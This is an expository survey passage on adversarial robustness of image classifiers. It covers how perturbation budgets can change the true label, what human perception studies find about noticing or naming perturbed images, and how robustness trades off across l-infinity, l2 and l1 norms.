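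The unwanted invariance from adversarial training also extended to larger perturbations than the protection did. A network trained at 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under attacks of 0.3 but only 7% under attacks of 0.4, so its resistance ended near its training budget. A network trained at 0.2, however, was worse than an ordinary one on label-changing edits of 0.3 and more.

Robust models are not more invariant in every respect. Tramèr and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to find two images of different classes that a robust model scores nearly identically. Other researchers had found that ordinary models often represent images of different classes almost identically in their hidden layers. Those searches put no limit on how much an image could change, whereas the experiments on digits limited the change and considered only the final label.

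### A correct proof about the wrong label

Some defences come with a mathematical proof. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network and proved that it gives the correct test label for at least 87% of the test digits under every l-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4.

On the 100 automated images at 0.4, the network returned the original test label for 96%, as expected from the proof. Its label matched what people now read for 63%. On the 50 hand-made images, it matched what people read for 12%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

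Both figures are what a model would score if it never changed its answer. People relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, which leaves 63% and 12% with their old labels. The network's labels almost never changed to match the changes people saw. The proof is still valid, but it guarantees that the network's answer matches the label of the original digit, and for many perturbations of 0.4 that label no longer describes the picture.

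How much this matters depends on the budget and on the perturbations a model will meet. One person made the images by hand while trying to change the label, so the 88% figure describes what a determined editor can do and does not apply to typical noise. At a budget of 0.3, the same editor changed the label of 26% of the digits, so a certificate at that size would have been less affected. A better editor might change more, so these percentages are lower limits on the share of digits for which each budget is too large.

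### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues give two reasons why these models score about 99% on the test set even though they ignore real changes in their images.

The training data contain no counterexamples to the model's answers. Training can succeed as long as no two training images with different labels are so close that perturbations within the budget could turn both into the same image. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost black and white, so a grey seven laid over a bright one never occurs. Even an unlimited supply of digits prepared this way might not include such a picture.

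Some features of the prepared data also predict the label and survive large perturbations, although people don't use them to name digits. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this number is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an eight, and an l-infinity perturbation of 0.4 doesn't destroy it. The number should reveal very little, since people write eights with both thin and thick pens.

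An artificial task makes the point precise. The first feature, x₁, is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second, x₂, is +1 or −1. It matches the label barely more often than chance in general, but about 95% of the time in the cleaned-up dataset. Many other features are weak and noisy.

A model that uses only x₂ is right about 95% of the time on the dataset, and its predictions don't change under any l-infinity perturbation of up to 0.99, because flipping x₂ takes a change of 1. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 to x₁ reverses the true label without changing the model's prediction. Against an attacker who can make that change, the model is always wrong. A model trained for plain accuracy uses x₁ and is nearly always right on unperturbed data, but it also gives some weight to the many weak features, which makes it vulnerable to tiny perturbations. This is the counterpart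 of Ilyas and colleagues' finding that predictive but fragile patterns cause sensitivity examples.

In the artificial task, a trainer who knows that x₂ is irrelevant can fix the problem by randomising it in the training data, so that the model has to rely on x₁. A similar approach for digits is to vary their rotation and position. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotated and shifted each digit slightly and then added an l-infinity perturbation. For each digit they sampled ten such movements, ran a 40-step attack on each, and trained on the worst result.

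As the budget grew, these networks scored worse by the usual count. That is partly a good sign, because at large budgets the usual count treats the old label as correct even for digits that people now read differently. The networks agreed with people more often than those trained without the movements, but at large budgets they still did worse than an ordinary network, so augmentation only partly solved the problem.

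### Objects in photographs

Tramèr and colleagues gave examples for photographs but ran no comparable experiment. In addition to replacing the goldfinch, a change with an l2 length of 19, they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry, a change with a length of 22. Beside it they printed the original crab with random noise of the same length. That noise changes each value by about 14/255 in a photograph of the usual ImageNet size, and the crab remains as recognisable as before. A model whose label stayed the same under every perturbation of length 22 would have to label both the strawberry and the noisy photograph a hermit crab. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict in any dataset with small objects, since a perturbation with a small l2 length can cover one.

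Current models are far from robust at such lengths. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) tested ImageNet models at an l2 length of 2.0, about a tenth of what the replacements need, and the best model reached 55.81% accuracy. These models were trained against l-infinity attacks, so training against l2 attacks might give better results, but the gap is large. The hermit crab example is therefore a warning about goals that researchers may set later.

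For l-infinity, the perturbation sizes that change an image's label are closer to those in use. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Co and colleagues in which a patterned perturbation of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Some defences on CIFAR-10 had aimed for robustness at 32/255, but perturbations of that size, computed by Tsipras and colleagues on a robust model, could blend one class into another. User studies by Sharif and colleagues had already found that changes of 25/255 can mislead people.

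### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is a quarter of 32/255, and most researchers have assumed it is too small to change what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with people in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, after training what was then the most robust model. The model correctly classified 93.68% of ordinary test photographs and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks.

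They had come to suspect the benchmark through their forecasts of what more training could achieve. They fitted a formula for the loss under attack to training runs with different network sizes and numbers of images, and used further runs to estimate the effect of image quality. For images of flawless quality, the formula is:

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but the 0.48 remains. A second fitted formula converts loss to accuracy, and a loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90%. If the formulas hold that far out, even unlimited computing power would leave a tenth of the test images misclassified.

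AutoAttack fooled the model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three members of the research team each assigned every attacked image to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as high or low, then did the same with the originals. OpenAI's GPT-4 provided a fourth classification of each attacked image.

The three people identified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and each did at least 21% worse than on the originals. GPT-4 identified 44% correctly. People made some of their mistakes because photographs of 32 by 32 pixels are hard to identify, but the attack caused the drop from the originals.

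Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges named it correctly, or if one judge did so with high confidence. They called the other 727 invalid. They called 39% of these, about 280 images, deceptive because most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the model. One photograph of a horse, for instance, had come to look like a dog. The remaining invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object of the right class.

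A deceptive image is the reverse of an invariance example. The model's answer and people's answers both change, so the model classifies the altered picture correctly, but the benchmark counts its answer as an error.

A change of 8/255 is too small to hide most objects, but the class of such a small photograph can depend on faint edges and textures, which the attack alters in the printed examples. The attacked model's robustness probably helps, since the gradients of robust models tend to follow the shapes of objects.

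If people would have correctly named all 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the 90% limit from their formulas. The match is suggestive but weak evidence, because the human figure depends on which images fooled this one model, and the formulas extrapolate far beyond any training run.

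Without the 727 invalid images, the model's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. This correction can only raise the model's accuracy, because the judges never saw the 7,371 attacked images that it had labelled "correctly". Any invariance examples among those images still count as successes. All three judges also belonged to the team that ran the study, and some photographs may have been unclear before the attack.

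Even on this generous count, invalid images make up 28% of the model's failures. The judges recognised the other 1,902 images, so most of the errors counted in the benchmark are real.

Invalid images can also occur during training. Bartoldson and colleagues ran the weaker ten-step attack used in adversarial training on the same horse, and the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. Training on it with the label "horse" would teach the model to ignore a change that people see. They show only this example and don't estimate how common such images are.

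### Robust accuracy and label checks since 2024

The benchmark figure has changed little since then. RobustBench still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' model first in April 2026. MeanSparse, a modified version of that model, had reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. Outside that ranking, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% with a large transformer and very long training. Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% in February 2026 with a smaller transformer, up from 71.31% for the same design without their method. Differences of a point or two are much smaller than the six points that invalid images accounted for in the 2024 study, and a new model can produce a different set of invalid images.

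Some later work checks labels with people instead of assuming that they stay the same. For example, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attack that lays a semi-transparent geometric pattern over a photograph. Six people sorted photographs into ten classes without a time limit, 25 at each of three pattern strengths, including none. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every strength, so a model that fails on these images is making a real mistake. The check needs only a handful of people, but it covers few images and a type of attack that doesn't fit within a small norm budget.

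*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) returns to the opposite failure, in which a model keeps its original label despite a large perturbation. According to the paper, it is an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to these large ones. In the digit experiments, training against small perturbations made models more likely to keep a label that no longer fitted, which suggests that the robustness may not carry over.

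## What people notice, and how they name perturbed images

Researchers often describe a perturbation as "perceptible" or "imperceptible", which can refer either to whether viewers can tell that someone altered the picture or to whether they give it a different name. The judges in the studies by Tramèr and colleagues and by Bartoldson and colleagues only named pictures, whereas an inspector who screens images before they reach a classifier has to spot the altered ones.

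People may call a digit by the same name despite obvious noise over it, even though a less obvious alteration, like the six's erased stroke, can change the name they give. Whether they notice an alteration often depends on having the original for comparison. Many laboratory tests let viewers compare an image with and without the change, but *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* points out that people rarely can in everyday life.

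People usually notice that something has been added to a scene before they can make out its shape. Lopes, Tavares and Mendonça (2025), in *Contrast affects stimulus detection in natural scenes*, tested people on events that appeared briefly in natural videos. Viewers needed less contrast to detect an event than to perceive its shape correctly.

### Contrast and spatial frequency

Vision scientists usually measure visibility with gratings, which are soft-edged light and dark stripes. The contrast of a grating is the difference between its highest and lowest luminance, divided by their sum. The contrast threshold is the lowest contrast that people detect reliably, and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold.

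Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, measured thresholds for three practised observers. On each trial the observers saw two brief exposures and chose the one that contained the grating. For a grating six degrees wide with two cycles per degree, the threshold was about 0.3%. (A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and a cycle is one light and one dark stripe.)

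This is finer than the steps of an ordinary digital image. The light from a typical screen rises roughly as the 2.2 power of the pixel value, so stripes alternating between 1/255 above and 1/255 below mid-grey have a contrast of about 1.7%. The smallest change that an 8-bit image can store may therefore be visible in good viewing conditions if it forms broad, regular stripes on a plain background.

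Sensitivity peaks at middle spatial frequencies and falls on both sides. *Quality Index for Stereoscopic Images by Separately Evaluating Adding and Subtracting* uses this approximation, where ω is the frequency in cycles per degree:

relative sensitivity = (0.31 + 0.69ω) × e^(−0.29ω).

The formula peaks at about 3 cycles per degree. Sensitivity falls to 40% of the peak at 10 cycles per degree and 4% at 20, so a pattern at 20 cycles per degree needs more than 20 times as much contrast as one at 3 to be equally visible.

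The same pixel noise can fall on different parts of this curve depending on how large the picture appears. If a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels fills five degrees, its finest possible pattern, which alternates from one pixel to the next, has about 22 cycles per degree, where people see poorly. An MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels shown at the same size has a finest pattern of only 2.8 cycles per degree, almost exactly at the peak. Noise has components at all frequencies up to these limits, so much of the photograph's noise, but not all of it, is too fine to see well.

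Sensitivity depends on frequency, luminance, colour, the size of the pattern and its distance from the point where the viewer is looking. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) comb

ines measurements from 18 studies into one model of these effects. The model's typical error is 3.59 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5. It covers simple patterns on uniform backgrounds; for a photograph, a model also has to account for masking.

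### Masking by texture

Masking occurs when one pattern makes another harder to see. Legge and Foley added their faint grating to a second grating, the masker, and measured the threshold again. When the masker's contrast was between 3.2% and 51.2%, the threshold was roughly proportional to that contrast raised to the power 0.62, so multiplying the contrast by ten raised the threshold about fourfold. Very weak maskers made the faint grating easier to detect.

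Masking was strongest when both gratings had the same spatial frequency. According to the fitted values, a masker with stripes twice as wide needed about six times the contrast to hide the grating equally well, and one with stripes half as wide needed three times the contrast. Fine noise is therefore harder to see on fine texture, such as fur or gravel, than on a broad gradient of the same contrast.

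Studies with photographs support this. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* cites earlier work which found that the more a target resembles the background, the worse people are at detecting it. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* describes an experiment that replaced a circular patch of a photograph with artificial texture. How well people spotted the patch depended on whether it replaced a texture-like area or one that contained scene structure.

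### Pooling many weak signals

A perturbation may be too weak to see at any one place and still be visible as a whole, because the visual system combines signals across the image. Models often describe this with a formula called Minkowski pooling:

total response = (|r₁|^m + |r₂|^m + … + |rₙ|^m)^(1/m).

Each r is the response of one local detector, such as a group of cells tuned to stripes of a particular width and location. The formula is the lp length from the earlier sections, with m in place of p and visual responses in place of pixel changes. If n detectors respond equally, the threshold falls as n^(−1/m).

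*Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold* (Meese and Summers, 2007) reports that the exponent is usually put at 3 to 4. With m = 4, a pattern that excites 16 times as many detectors has half the threshold. When Legge and Foley made the grating eight times as wide, observers' thresholds fell by factors of 1.6 to 1.8, close to the factor of 1.7 (the fourth root of 8) that m = 4 predicts.

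Watson and Ahumada (2005), in *A standard model for foveal detection of spatial contrast*, used ModelFest, a public dataset of thresholds for 43 patterns from each of 16 observers, to fit models that combine contrast sensitivity with this kind of pooling.

With an exponent of 4, spreading a perturbation out makes it less visible if its l2 length is fixed, but more visible if its l-infinity length is fixed. Suppose an attacker spreads a perturbation over 16 times the area of a plain background. With the l2 length fixed, each local change becomes a quarter as large, and the total response is ¼ × 16^(1/4), or half of what it was. With the l-infinity length fixed, every local change keeps its size and the total response doubles.

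The exponent is not settled, however. Many researchers took the weak pooling as a sign that the brain doesn't add up the signals, and that a larger pattern only gives more chances for some detector to respond, but Meese and Summers dispute this. They used a grating in which alternate patches, arranged like the squares of a chessboard, faded to nothing. Filling in the faded patches doubled the total contrast without making the pattern wider. For the one observer in this experiment, the threshold fell by about 5 decibels, a factor of 1.8, whereas a fourth-root rule predicts a factor of only 1.2.

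When six other observers had to detect the same patterns on top of a strong grating, the factor was about 2, as if the visual system added contrast in full. Meese and Summers think the usual experiments underestimate pooling, partly because a wider pattern extends into less sensitive parts of the retina. In *A spatial standard observer based on contrast energy*, Ahumada and Watson propose a standard that sums squared contrast, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.

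### Noise on a digit, noise on a photograph, and a missing stroke

Noise is easy to see on an MNIST digit. A background pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 gives off about 7% as much light as a white pixel, while its neighbours give off almost none. The black background has no texture to mask the noise, the visual system pools the signal from hundreds of pixels, and enlarging the digit brings the noise close to the spatial frequencies people see best. People can still read the digit because ink at 0.7 gives off about six times as much light as the noise.

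Exact predictions for a black background are risky, because a model calibrated on the ModelFest patterns has to extrapolate to black. HDR-VDP's *About the data set*, which documents test data for a program that predicts visible differences, reports that these patterns appeared on a uniform background of 30 candelas per square metre.

In a photograph, a change of 8/255 can disappear in grass or fur but show up as grain in a clear sky. An l-infinity attack usually changes both equally. The outlines of objects usually survive. Borji ran an edge detector on attacked photographs of a panda and found the edges almost intact at small perturbations, which helps explain why people still call it a panda.

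The missing stroke is a large, full-contrast change on a plain background, so anyone who compares the two pictures will see it. Contrast and masking don't predict that someone without the original will notice the change, because the erased area is as black as the rest of the background. That viewer could suspect a change only if the remaining digit didn't look like something a person would write.

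Applying the exponent of 4 directly to pixel changes gives a length of 8^(1/4), or 1.68, for erasing the eight-pixel stroke and 1.59 for changing all 784 pixels by 0.3. By this kind of norm, the two changes are about equally noticeable, although only erasing the stroke turns the six into a five.

### Equal lengths and unequal visibility

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) looked for distortions of a photograph that people begin to notice at l2 lengths as different as possible. These lengths would all be the same if l2 length determined visibility.

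Some models turn an image into a list of responses, as the visual system does. For a small perturbation δ, the squared change in such a model's responses is δᵀJδ, where J is a matrix computed from the model's gradients at that image. Among all perturbations of l2 length 1, the eigenvector of J with the largest eigenvalue changes the responses most, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue changes them least. The model predicts that the l2 length at which people start to notice an eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue. For example, if two eigenvectors have eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the model predicts that people need ten times as much of the second to notice it. A model that compares pixels by l2 length has equal eigenvalues, so it predicts no difference.

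Viewers saw a photograph and a distorted version of it for one second each and chose the more distorted one. The threshold was the distortion length at which they were right 75% of the time. Berardino and colleagues repeated this for six photographs. Ten people judged distortions from an object-recognition network, and 19 judged distortions from models trained on human ratings of image quality.

The thresholds differed substantially, so two distortions with the same l2 length can differ greatly in visibility. To illustrate the distortions, Berardino and colleagues multiplied the ones predicted to be most noticeable by 4 and the ones predicted to be least noticeable by 30. (These factors are display settings and do not give the measured thresholds.)

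Small models of early vision made the best predictions. One with 12 parameters clearly beat a generic network with 436,908 parameters in this test, although both were trained on the same ratings and the network predicted new ratings slightly better (a correlation of 0.86, against 0.82 for the small model). The small model divides each response by the local brightness and contrast, which produces masking. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) notes that the method can't distinguish between models that agree on the two extreme distortions, because it tests only those.

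In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a different pixel norm would do better. They had surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of those did so because other papers had, and none gave evidence that the norms match human perception.

In one study, participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. Each press of an arrow key strengthened a perturbation, and they kept going until they could just notice a difference. They could also step back to the original. Eight perturbations changed chosen pixels by equal amounts, for example in a rectangle, in scattered dots or around the animal's eyes. Two others came from standard attacks. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all four attention checks.

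If people judged changes by a particular norm, all perturbations of one photograph would have the same length in that norm when they became noticeable. The medians were far apart (lengths converted here to the scale from 0 to 1):

| Norm | Photograph | First perturbation | Second perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | panda | fast gradient sign method: 4,190 | 96 scattered pixels: 35 |
| l2 | macaw | PGD attack: 4.1 | equal change to every value: 17.3 |
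| l-infinity | cat | rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels: 0.14 | square of 101 by 101 pixels: 0.05 |

Another comparison rules out every pixel norm as a measure of what people notice. Two perturbations of the cat each changed 288 red values by equal amounts, so at equal strength they had the same p-norm for every p. People noticed the change at a median strength of 37 on the 255-step scale when it was around the eyes, but at 62 when it was scattered over the picture. Colour mattered too. On the panda, people noticed changes to all three colours of 96 pixels at 31, compared with 57.5 for changes to the red values of 288 pixels.

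Changes to a larger area were not always easier to see. In the panda image, participants noticed a change to a central square at a median strength of 6, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal. Many participants never noticed a change to one pixel's red value, even at a strength of 128, half of the full range.

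The norm with p = 3 varied least across the perturbations, though it still varied considerably, and the comparison rests on only three photographs. The exponent is close to the pooling exponents in models of vision, which may not be a coincidence. But those models pool responses that already reflect contrast sensitivity and masking, while Sen and colleagues applied their norms to raw pixel changes.

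### Spotting an attack without the original

Participants in Sen and colleagues' experiment had the advantage of knowing that a change was coming and being able to watch it appear. They noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation of the panda at an l1 length equivalent to an average change of about 4/255 per value. That is half the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which many papers treat as imperceptible.

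People do much worse when they see only the final picture. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, gave people 50 images in random order, 25 attacked and 25 clean, and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". The averages over ten groups were:

| l-infinity budget | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged (false alarms) |
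|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% |

The 42% figure understates how visible the perturbations were. Participants rarely called a clean image perturbed, so they evidently needed strong evidence before they flagged anything. Signal detection theory has a standard correction for this caution, which assumes that the impression of tampering is normally distributed with the same spread for clean and perturbed images. With that correction, viewers who favored neither answer would have sorted 82% of the images correctly at 16/255 and 67% at 8/255. Participants actually sorted 70% and 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

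False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. In a test where half the images had been attacked, about 95% of those that participants flagged at 16/255 had been attacked. If only one image in a hundred were attacked, the same participants would be right about fewer than a fifth of the images they flagged.

In a second study, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from the remaining two. All 40 images had been attacked, so these percentages rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would detect them. They also show that attacks with the same budget can differ widely in how noticeable they are. The attack people picked most often had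 a slightly smaller average change per value than the runner-up, 0.054 against 0.059.

### Perturbations built to mislead people

The largest experiment here on naming is by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They recruited 399 people online and ran a separate study for each of three norms, with 201 participants for l0 and 99 each for l2 and l-infinity. Each participant saw 25 images in one of three conditions:

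- unaltered images;
- adversarial images made to fool a network, with no attempt to mislead people;
- adversarial images made to mislead both the network and people.

Sharif and colleagues asked participants to choose one of ten labels for each image and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Participants saw only one version of each picture, so they couldn't compare it with the original. Because the images were tiny, each was shown at its original size and at two and four times that size. The attacks targeted the adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had published for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

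| Images | l0, MNIST | l2 length 6, CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 0.1, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| Ordinary attack | 97% | 89% | 79% |
| Attack built to mislead people | 3% | 57% | 36% |

The percentages give the share of answers that matched the original label. On the digits, the ordinary attack scattered specks over 4.90% of the pixels on average, or about 38, and people still read the original digit. The misleading versions erased a stroke by changing about as many pixels (4.48%, or about 35), and almost nobody read the original digit.

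A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor while checking the network's answer. The digits show what the l0 budget allows, but an automatic attack would be unlikely to produce them unless designed to. Sharif and colleagues say more generally that their results do not imply that the adversarial images in earlier papers were perceptible.

A program made both the ordinary and the misleading attacks on the photographs. For the ordinary attacks, it started from, or steered towards, pictures with a high similarity score, and for the misleading ones, pictures with a low score. The l2 budget of 6 was 12 times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the l-infinity budget of 0.1 was about three times the usual one. Even the ordinary l-infinity attack lowered naming accuracy from 91% to 79%, so a budget of 0.1 is large enough to affect naming.

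Every perturbation in the l-infinity study would also have fitted within the l2 budget of 6, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.1 gives an l2 length of 5.5. The l-infinity budget is therefore not the more permissive one, despite the gap between 57% and 36%. The l2 search probably missed perturbations that would have misled more people.

People's confidence helps to show whether they saw a different object or were just confused. Those who saw the misleading digits were nearly as confident as those who saw unaltered ones (4.19 against 4.47), which suggests that they read a clear but different digit. For the misleading photographs, confidence fell from well over 4 to about 3. Many of those pictures had probably become hard to recognise without looking convincingly like another class.

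Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how people named images, not whether the attacks were conspicuous. The 97% for ordinary attacks on digits therefore doesn't measure whether people noticed anything odd. They also point out that smaller budgets might make it impossible to mislead people, but could also prevent ordinary attacks from fooling the networks.

### Perturbations that sway a choice

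Some perturbations influence people's choices without clearly changing what they would call the picture. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues flashed photographs for less than a tenth of a second and asked people to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed the perturbations to fool many networks at once and gave them an l-infinity length of 32/255, which Sharif and colleagues describe as larger than usual.

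People made more errors on these images than on the same photographs with the perturbation turned upside down. Flipping a perturbation doesn't change its length in any norm, so the extra errors came from its pattern. The short exposure probably mattered too, since it left people little time to look for the features they normally rely on.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the brief flash in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither had to look anything like one. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2/255. The bias was small, and people had to choose between two pictures they would otherwise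 have given the same name.

Perturbations can affect people much more strongly when they are computed on adversarially trained networks. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used l2 budgets of up to 30 on photographs of the usual ImageNet size. A perturbation of length 30, if spread evenly, changes each value by about 20/255. Perturbations computed on ordinary networks hardly affected how people categorised the photographs, while those computed on adversarially trained networks often changed the category people reported and could steer it towards a chosen one. This fits the earlier finding that the gradients of robust models tend to follow the shapes of objects.

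## Choosing a measure and a budget for attacks and defences

A classifier that withstands attacks under one norm can fail badly under another. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each version under three norms. They wanted to compare optimisers, and these are their figures for the standard one:

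| Attacks used in training | No attack | l-infinity 8/255 | l2 0.5 | l1 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 78.6% | 45.8% | 58.2% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| l2 | 87.6% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| l1 | 84.1% | 17.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| l-infinity and l1 | 79.2% | 40.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 40.4% |

The last column is the union accuracy, the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly under each of the three attacks. After l-infinity training it was only 8.1%, because the network misclassified nearly every photograph under the l1 attack. That attack can push about two dozen colour values as far as the pixel range allows, whereas the training attacks never changed a value by more than 8/255. Training on both kinds of attack raised the union accuracy to 40.4% but lowered l-infinity accuracy by five percentage points.

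The size of the gap also depends on the architecture. Yan and colleagues trained a vision transformer only against l-infinity attacks, and it kept 32.6% accuracy under l1 attacks, though its accuracy under l-infinity attacks was just 31.0%.

### Why two norms can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that no classifier can resist both l-infinity and l1 attacks in a simple task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. The task has one strong feature of +1 or −1 and many weak ones. Suppose again that there are 784 weak features, each with a mean of +0.107 or −0.107.

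A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any l-infinity perturbation below 1, but an l1 budget of 2 is enough to reverse that feature. A classifier that adds up the weak features is more robust to l1 attacks but less robust to l-infinity attacks. The sum averages 84, so an l1 attacker needs a budget of about 84 to cancel it, while an l-infinity budget of 0.214 is enough to reverse every weak feature.

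Using both kinds of feature doesn't help. If the strong feature indicates class A and the weak ones class B, an l-infinity attacker may have reversed the weak features of an A, or an l1 attacker may have reversed the strong feature of a B. The two cases look exactly alike, so any answer is wrong in one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

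The conflict between norms is less extreme for real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and an l1 budget of 7.8. The network trained only on l-infinity attacks had 71.0% accuracy against them, but only 16.4% when the attacker could use either norm. Training on whichever attack was worse for each image raised the latter figure to 61.1%. Without any conflict it could have reached 66.2%, the l1-trained network's accuracy against l1 attacks, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about five points.

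An MNIST network trained against perturbations in three norms at once reached only 52% accuracy against attacks that use no gradients. It had learned the same kind of pixel thresholds as the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on l-infinity alone, which hid its gradients in the same way.

The l2 norm causes less trouble at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. In the table, the network trained on l-infinity and l1 attacks was almost as accurate under l2 attacks as the network trained on l2 attacks. The linear case suggests why. An l2 attack can change the output of a linear classifier with gradient g by up to ε₂‖g‖₂, and the squared l2 length of g is never more than its l1 length times its largest absolute entry. At least one of the other two attacks can therefore change the output by √(ε₁ε∞) × ‖g‖₂ or more, if the pixel range is ignored. With an l1 budget of 12 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255,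 the square root is 0.61. This exceeds the l2 budget of 0.5, so a linear classifier that resists the other two attacks also resists the l2 attack.

The argument fails at an l2 budget of 1.5, where the protection is also much weaker. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2022 method that trains on l-infinity and l1 attacks. Its accuracy was 41.0% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and 52.9% at an l1 budget of 12, but only 25.5% at an l2 budget of 1.5.

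An attacker can also mix perturbation types, for example by using half of each budget. For a linear classifier, the mixture is no more effective than the better of the two attacks alone. Tramèr and Boneh found nearly the same result on CIFAR-10, where mixing l-infinity and l1 lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing l-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts did more damage, lowering a different model's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, that mixture lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

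### Recent results for several norms at once

Progress on union accuracy has been slow, and the figures are hard to compare. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reported 47.0% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, up from 40.6% for earlier methods, with budgets of 0.03 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1. Yan and colleagues' best figure at almost the same budgets is 40.6%, with a larger network and a different optimiser. Robustness has probably not declined, because the two studies used different attacks, and l1 attacks in particular have improved since 2019.

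Jin and colleagues obtained 59.9% with the l-infinity budget lowered to 2/255. With that budget at 8/255 and the l2 budget raised to 1.5, they obtained 37.5%. Their method, which discourages correlations among a network's weights, improved on the previous best by less than one point in both cases. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each input. On harder datasets, it reached 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Yan and colleagues reached 20.17% on a sample of 2,000 photographs from the full 1,000-class ImageNet.

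Most published models are tested under only one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench under several norms, and their worst-case accuracy averaged 23.5 percentage points below their l-infinity accuracy. For the models trained against l-infinity attacks, l1 attacks were consistently the most damaging.

### Attacks that ignore an l-infinity limit

Mądry's group invited attackers to fool its adversarially trained MNIST network, provided no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that condition to show how much it excludes. Their attack, EAD, minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's l1 length and squared l2 length, plus a term that rewards a wrong answer. They computed the perturbations on three undefended networks and then tried them on the defended one. A "confidence"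 setting sets how far the wrong class must lead on the undefended networks, and a larger lead makes the attack more likely to fool the defended one.

| Attack on 1,000 digits | Success | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, low confidence | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, higher confidence | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

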